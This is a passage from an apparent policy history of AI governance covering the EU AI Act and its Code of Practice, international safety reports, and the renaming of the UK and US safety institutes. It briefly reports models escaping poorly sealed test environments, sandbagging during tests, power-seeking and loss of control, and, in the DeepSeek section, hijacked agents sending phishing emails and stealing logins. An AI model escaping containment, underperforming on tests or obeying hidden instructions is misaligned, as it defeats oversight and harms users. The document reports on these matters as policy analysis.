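The network's own tests provide much of the case for waiting. Small changes in method altered the results, and model judges often disagreed with people. A token limit that seemed generous in July 2025 would have been much too low for the hardest tests of the following spring. A committee that had written that limit into a standard might not have reviewed it until 2030. Meanwhile, developers could have met the standard with a test that understated what their models could do.

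Some people, however, have to make decisions before the science settles. A hospital choosing between two models needs comparable results. A court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and without an accepted method each side can bring an expert with a different test. Developers have also asked for common rules. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the UK and US institutes to work them out. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares the situation to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded, and wants governments to strengthen the network.

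A standard that sets a pass mark for hacking ability needs a test that stays informative for several years, and nobody has one. A standard could require testers to keep dangerous agents away from outside networks without such a test. After models had escaped from badly sealed test environments, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards of this kind and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

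NIST made a similar distinction in its 2024 plan for AI standards. It considered incident response ready to standardise, but thought methods for explaining a model's internal workings needed more basic research. It also considered shared testing practices ready, which looks optimistic after the network's experience with agents.

Standard methods can keep test questions private. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden data with common scoring, so that developers cannot train on the answers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the programme's first subjects. Developers can compare their results without seeing the questions, but they have to trust that NIST chose good ones.

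### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also needed to know what the research had established. The International AI Safety Report, the review led by Bengio that countries had commissioned at Bletchley, summarises this for them. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Around 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations advises them.

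The report reviews published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Its writers don't test models themselves. It contains no requirements or policy recommendations, so companies have nothing to comply with. It most closely resembles a climate assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The format suits an unsettled science because the writers can report that experts disagree about loss of control, whereas a committee setting a pass mark has to choose a number. But the review is limited by the quality of the published research, and companies don't publish some of the most relevant results.

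The report now has a counterpart with a wider membership. On 1 July 2026 the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states had agreed to establish, published its first assessment. Finlay would like the panel and the network to decide together what to measure and how, which would give countries without an institute some influence over the tests.

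## How the EU turned safety ideas into legal duties, 2021 to 2025

The European Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product safety law. EU rules already required makers of toys and medical devices to check their products against legal requirements and prepare a technical file before selling them. The Commission applied the same method to AI and sorted systems by intended use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, lists the proposal's categories as unacceptable, high and limited risk. The proposal barred governments from using AI to score citizens' trustworthiness. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and needed checks before sale, while a chatbot mostly had to make clear that it was a machine.

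A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit the draft's list of uses. The same language model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. Under the draft, most duties would have fallen on the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool, although only the original developer knew how the training had gone and could change the model. The list also left out the danger that a model might help somebody make a pathogen, because nobody sells a model for that purpose.

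### How general-purpose models entered the law

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, began urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI. National governments took up the question in 2022 and agreed that December that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, so it can hardly have caused that decision, but it made the subject far more prominent. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further, voting to make developers of "foundation models" identify and reduce risks before release, regardless of how customers planned to use the models.

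Some companies resisted. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME later published, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. The most serious opposition came from governments in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. France, Germany and Italy had signed the declaration there, but now proposed codes of conduct for model developers, initially without penalties. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Both companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves.

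Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Under it, all providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, those with the most capable models would have more, and a code of practice would supply the details. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* calls the provisions a last-minute "Band-Aid" that left much of the content to guidance and soft law. The criticism of the content is fair, though the idea was older than "last-minute" suggests.

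### What the law requires

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, like that of a frontier model, so the legislators added a numerical threshold to make it usable. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

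The EU number is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. To check whether a planned model will cross the threshold, a developer can use a common estimate that allows six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of training text. For 300 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

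The provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The lighter duties have a much lower threshold. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations.

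The high threshold has become outdated. The drafters of the Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross 10²⁵ within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to contest their classification. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). That summer's amendments to the act left the number unchanged.

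All providers of general-purpose models have four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the authorities on request
- explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining
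- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers that release a model under a genuinely open licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 places four additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU; track and report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols", although hardly any existed for frontier models. Legislators did not specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be or who should test it.

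These duties began on 2 August 2025. Enforcement started a year later, and models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses but did not change this timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

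The AI Office organised the drafting, but independent experts wrote the text. They split the work among four groups, three of which dealt with safety. The nine people who chaired those three groups signed the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

Several of them came from the research network that had advised governments in 2023. Bengio was leading the International AI Safety Report, and Daniel Privitera was one of its lead writers. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI. Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped set up the UK institute while advising the British government. Others had different backgrounds, such as Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. So some of the research field's own members decided what the required paperwork should contain.

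Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting for the Code of Practice on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November, and the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports that they received 354 written responses. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The law set a deadline of 2 May for the Code, but the final version appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

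Participants could answer polls, send comments and ask to speak, though MediaLaws reports that only ten people per meeting could do so. None of them helped to write the text. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which MediaLaws regards as unfair to civil society and academics. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* mentions plans to invite civil society organisations too, so they may not have been fully excluded. But a large company could assign several people to each draft, while a small charity often had one person who also had another job.

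The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. The Code is best understood as a method of compliance that the Commission has accepted in advance. MediaLaws overstates its effect by describing adherence as giving providers a presumption of compliance. The law reserves that presumption for formal European standards, and under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

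### The risks that every provider must assess

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Providers must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
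- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to health, fundamental rights and society. Examples include discrimination and concentration of power, but each provider decides whether its model creates them.

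Loss of control is a long-standing concern of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The chapter names power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes, both of which the theory of instrumental convergence predicted. In the 2000s, readers could accept or reject that theory without consequence. A provider must now document how its model might escape control, test the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate the probability and severity of harm, even if its managers find the theory unconvincing.

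The estimate may still be weak. The chapter accepts a one-word estimate, such as "moderate", if that format is adequate. Its definition of deception includes a model deliberately underperforming when it recognises a test, and it requires providers to use the best available methods to reduce this. No method reliably rules it out, so an inspector can check that the provider used good methods but not that the estimate is right.

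### From company policy to safety framework

The first commitment is to have a safety framework. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Paul Christiano's former colleagues at what became METR promoted the same idea. The basic rule is that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

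*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. The Code was new mainly in the conditions it attached to these measures. Before it, a company could write vague thresholds, revise them when they became inconvenient, and decide for itself how much to tell the public.

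For each of the four risks, the Code requires the provider to define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached, and the provider must estimate when it expects to reach it. In its framework, the provider names who is responsible and explains which protections each tier triggers. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. At least once a year, the provider must review whether it has followed the framework and record any failures to do so.

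Most importantly, a provider that follows the Code will only continue developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The provider writes its own definition of "acceptable" and must justify it to the AI Office. This makes a reckless definition harder to defend, but two providers could still set different limits for the same danger and both follow the Code.

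METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines sample wording, based mainly on the Code, with blank sections for a hypothetical developer to complete. The template could save a small company months of work, but a less careful company could treat it as a form and fill in the blanks without changing anything it does.

### The model report and security

The framework covers a provider's general approach, and a Model Report explains how that approach applies to one model. Such reports come partly from work in AI ethics. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents accompanying a model that describe its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Frontier developers later published much longer "system cards", but they chose what to include.

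Under the Code, the provider must give the AI Office a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and state what would make that argument fail. It must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and compare the model with and without its safeguards. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can request more. Reading these examples can reveal a common problem, which is that a score may look convincing even though the model misunderstood the task.

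The public will see much less, because a provider has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider may also remove commercial secrets from the summary.

For security, the provider must name the attackers it aims to keep out. At a minimum, these must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The think tank RAND had described almost the same group, with a budget in dollars, as a category for comparing attackers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the Code cites. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one anybody can already download.

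### Outside evaluation and incident reports

AI developers first let outsiders test their models voluntarily. In early 2023 Christiano's Alignment Research Center examined early versions of GPT-4 to see whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI did not let the testers retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the version that went on sale. The UK and US institutes later faced similar limits when they tested models shortly before release.

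Samwald and colleagues turned several of the testers' complaints into commitments. Besides running its own tests, a provider must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They need suitable access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially or otherwise, so a small firm that relied on one developer's fees would probably not qualify.

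A provider can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the provider searched early but found nobody qualified, in which case it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. This second exception is practical in a field with few specialists, but providers could use it as an excuse. After release, the provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and it may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

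The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

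The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. The most serious case in the UK institute's July 2026 incident would probably count as a near miss, since it caused no known harm. A provider may still have to update its Model Report after a near miss if the event undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

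### An example: one model and its documents

Suppose a company has signed the Code but has no framework yet. On 1 September 2026, it settles its plans for the 300-billion-parameter model. It knows from the estimate above that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and it hopes to release the model in the EU on 1 March 2027.

| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notify the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
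| 13 October 2026 | Approve its safety framework, within four weeks of that notification |
| 20 October 2026 | Give the AI Office the full framework, five business days later |
| Before release | Run lighter tests during development, then complete a full risk assessment with outside evaluators |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report; publish the training summary; have the technical documentation, customer information and copyright policy ready |
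| 1 September 2027 | Update the Model Report, if this is still among its most capable models and its abilities or tendencies have changed |
| 1 March 2028 | Complete a review of the framework |
| 1 March 2037 | Keep the safety documentation until at least this date |

If the company acts in good faith, the AI Office may let it deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, on 22 March. The company would still have to send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead. A company with an existing framework would update it instead of writing a new one.

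The difficult work happens in the row without a date. Imagine that the company's framework requires extra protection if the model raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory task by 15 percentage points. Outside evaluators run a trial in which 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it:

uplift = 12/40 − 8/40 = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

The result, 10 points, is below the limit. But with so few participants, the usual 95 per cent range runs from about −9 to 29 points, so the true uplift could easily be above 15. The Code calls for a safety margin but does not set its size. The company could treat the model as having reached the tier and strengthen its safeguards, or run a larger trial. It could also report 10 points, call the risk "moderate" and argue that its existing margin is enough.

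All three responses would produce a complete set of documents, so somebody at the AI Office has to notice the size of the trial and ask about the range to tell a sound argument from a poor one.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, which had opposed binding rules for models in 2023. Several smaller signatories probably have no model above the threshold, so the safety chapter does not affect them. No major Chinese developer appears on the list.

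Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter was an overreach. Google signed the whole Code but complained about copyright, slower approvals and the possible exposure of trade secrets.

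xAI's choice is revealing because it accepted the longest and most technical chapter and rejected the shorter ones. For at least some companies, the argument over the Code was about access to training data more than about testing for dangerous abilities.

Companies that refuse to sign still have the same legal duties. Meta has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the act, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden because the AI Office already knows what they have agreed to do. A company that doesn't sign can choose its methods more freely, but it has to persuade officials that those methods are good enough.

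### Too heavy or too weak

A week before the Code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the act by two years because they thought the rules were unclear and would hold European firms back. The argument has some force for a company whose model took just over 10²⁵ operations to train, since it may owe the full set of duties for a model well behind the frontier. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail and seek help from the AI Office, but this is little use to a firm too large to qualify and still far smaller than Google.

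Critics on the other side thought the industry had already won too many concessions. The first draft required every provider to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third made this assessment optional. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the drafters were rewriting what legislators had agreed. The final version partly reversed the change by requiring providers to consider risks to fundamental rights.

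Protection for whistleblowers also weakened. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks. The final text lists non-retaliation as one example of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs said that gaps in the law remained and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

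The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, objected that the AI Office would receive the most useful information only when a model was going on sale. The example timetable supports this objection. Officials would have the company's general framework more than four months before release, but they might not see the results for the actual model until release day. They could still act afterwards, but withdrawing a popular product is much harder than delaying it, and nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

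The two complaints are compatible, because a provider may have to write many documents and still have wide discretion over what those documents must prove. This is roughly what people fear when they say that safety has become compliance. But the Code also requires outside testers, random samples and a decision not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, and a company cannot meet these requirements with paperwork alone.

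Much therefore depends on the people who read the reports. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, recruit faster and pay much more. They cited the UK institute as a model for recruitment, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The EU now had to compete with London for people who could judge whether a company had met its legal duties.

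## The removal of "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025

Before any of the institutes was renamed, the US federal government dropped its main compliance requirement for frontier AI developers. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the largest developers to report their training runs and test results to the Commerce Department. The revoking order, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but gives no reason specific to AI.

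The revocation did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), but Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the results of her year in charge included testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

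### Vance in Paris

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and its French hosts named it the AI Action Summit. The US institute's staff took no part, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025). Vice President JD Vance, the American speaker, said he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity" (CyberScoop, 2025). He argued that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

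The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries supported, according to the Associated Press (2025). Britain did not sign it either.

Business and free-market groups were pleased with the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its support for "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be free to build and sell new technology without first getting permission. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also welcomed it, but quoted Vance's assurance that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

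Vance mainly criticized European regulation. His objections hardly applied to the US institute, which tested models with their developers' agreement and could not regulate anyone.

### Britain chooses "security"

Three days after the summit, the British Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

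The founding documents do not fully support these claims. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", and its plans for early evaluations included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. The UK Government's launch announcement promised to explore "all the risks", starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle therefore removed part of the original mandate when he ruled out work on bias. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had not been among the planned evaluation topics, perhaps to reassure Washington, where Trump's officials often accused regulators of censorship.

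Dropping discrimination as a subject made less difference to the institute's published testing. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 had covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and safeguards, but not discrimination. Hogarth's description therefore fits the best-known tests better than it fits the founding text.

Loss of human control stayed in the UK institute's remit. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He also said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge,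 which supports projects to reduce discrimination.

Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation to assess models' scientific abilities. He told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. The government would share the results with allies but not with the public.

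On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its models could improve public services. Ministers were now seeking business partnerships with a company whose models their institute tested. Kyle said the testing was "not a barrier to market access", which had been the case since it began.

### The cuts at NIST

In Washington the immediate threat was to jobs. On 19 February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, mostly recent hires still on probation, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip factories. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, warned in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the cuts, if confirmed, would severely damage the government's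 ability to do AI research.

In the first round of dismissals, on 3 March, NIST let 73 probationary employees go, only about 15 per cent of the expected number, Axios (2025) reported. Of these, 42 worked in the chip offices, and none were technical staff. The institute had lost its director and its political support, but this round did not remove its scientists. The figures exclude people who left by choice, and some probably did so because they expected mass dismissals.

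### The American mandate

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said of the earlier period, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had issued only voluntary guidance, so it had no binding standards to lift. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by American national security standards. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the wording "somewhat contradictory".

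The list of tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is more precise. The table compares it with the institute's first mandate and its 2024 strategy.

| Task | 2023–24 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
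| Testing | Test advanced models before and after release, by agreement | Test by agreement, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Help to develop standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content | Write guidelines on security and help industry to develop voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Assess foreign systems' abilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and hostile influence |
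| Other governments | Coordinate with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad; ensure US dominance of international AI standards |

Voluntary testing and technical guidelines survived almost intact. The last two rows contain the largest changes, and both concern competition between countries.

Biden's order gave escape from human control through deception as one of its three examples of danger. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" leave it out, although the words "such as" allow CAISI to study it. His list does mention covert and malicious behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems. A researcher worried about deception by an American model would have to justify the work under a heading written for other risks.

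### Staff, budgets and publications

The British institute grew after its renaming. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to reach 50 to 60 by the end of the year. DSIT, the institute's parent department, put the number of technical staff at more than 100 in its annual report for 2025–26. The number of models tested rose from 16 by November 2024 to more than 30. Some of this growth began before Kyle's speech, so the new name cannot explain all of it, but the growth is evidence against the idea that "security" was a euphemism for closing the institute.

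The UK institute's published research stayed on much the same subjects. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a mission centred on "the most serious risks" from AI. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covered the same main areas as its 2024 tests. For example, DIGIT's summary of the report says that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from below 5 per cent. The institute was also funding alignment research by outside scientists, which suggests that its concerns extended beyond criminals and hostile states.

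The AI Security Institute also continued some work on social effects. Chris Summerfield, whom it had hired to lead its research on societal impacts, was still a research director in 2026, and that February the institute announced a project on the "security and societal implications" of AI voices. But its links with the intelligence services became more visible. The institute said its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also said that Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board.

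The American institute's budget barely changed. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on Granted AI, a commercial blog about research grants, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in 2026, the same as in the two previous years. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). NIST (2026) then requested $28 million for the 2027 financial year, up from a baseline of $11 million. It justified the increase by citing the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Officials under Biden had requested considerably less, and had wanted the money to make AI safer rather than to help American companies win.

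CAISI's technical publications changed less than its budget requests. In the year before it was renamed, it published two drafts on misuse risk and two joint reports on unreleased American models. Afterwards it drafted guidance on automated benchmarks and began work on standards for agents. NIST's news pages also list joint work with the British institute under their new names. The institute's measurement work seems to have changed little, with the evaluation of DeepSeek the clearest departure.

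### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. It released its findings on DeepSeek on 30 September.

Its staff compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

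| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1 |
| Cost | One US model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for US models |
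| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January |

The jailbreaking result is the most convincing. CAISI used a common technique against R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, and the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is far too large to be explained by a few odd questions. The result shows that an attacker needed much less effort with DeepSeek's models, but not that the American ones were safe against a determined attacker. Kyle had said in February that the British institute could get round the safeguards of every model it had tested.

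Hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it abandons its user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The hijacking result is useful but harder to interpret, because the announcement gives only the ratio, as it does for political content. A ratio of 12 could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 against 5, and a company choosing a model would want to know the actual rates.

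The claim in the announcement's heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" is broader than the evidence beneath it, which covers only one American model. Cost also depends on who runs the system. A company can run DeepSeek's models on its own computers, and gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison that could be run that way.

Lutnick, a cabinet minister, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although the 2024 reports had warned readers against such conclusions. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". CAISI also had orders to promote American AI, and outsiders could not repeat its private tests. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but a British or Singaporean replication would have been more persuasive than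 Lutnick's comments.

CAISI examined market share and price, which have little to do with preventing harm. It also tested for Communist Party narratives, a form of political bias. British ministers had just told their own institute to leave political bias alone, but CAISI could study it when the model was Chinese and the issue was foreign influence.

### Rebranding, narrowing or better measurement

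Some observers thought only the institutes' names had changed. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The technical work on both sides of the Atlantic supports this reading. Safety advocates also had good reason to adopt it in public, because survival under any name was a success after the February reports, and a new name made it easier for Republicans to fund the work.

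A month after his first article, Carvao argued that the American renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The DeepSeek evaluation and the budget request support his point about competition. He is less persuasive if he means that CAISI abandoned risk, since it has examined hijacked agents and jailbroken models, the kind of risk the old institute studied.

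In Britain, MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role" for the institute, which would now look at fraud and child abuse material as well as existential risks. Critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, saw a turn away from safety towards national security. Both descriptions are accurate, because the institute added crime to its remit and dropped discrimination.

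One could also defend the changes as a return to what scientists can measure, which works reasonably well for the American list but not for the British one. Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists and should not decide what counts as bias, and Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" suggests a similar preference. The American list fits this defence because testers can count solved cyber tasks more easily than they can estimate the chance of losing control. But Kyle dropped bias, which *Gender Shades* had measured in commercial products in 2018, and kept loss of control, which nobody can measure reliably. His choice therefore reflected a judgement about which harms were most serious, and perhaps which were politically safest.

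The people with the most to lose were those who might suffer discrimination from AI systems and the researchers who wanted government to test frontier models for it. Kyle's department had other programmes that supported projects to reduce bias, but that is different from examining a powerful model before millions of people use it. Such testing for bias was no longer part of the AI Security Institute's job, although it had the staff and access to do it.

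## Alignment research inside the UK institute

Peter Kyle narrowed the AI Security Institute's remit in 2025 but kept loss of human control in it, and some of the institute's staff work on preventing that loss as well as measuring the risk. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (work that could help both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other staff study how to design better evaluations and get the best performance out of a model during a test.

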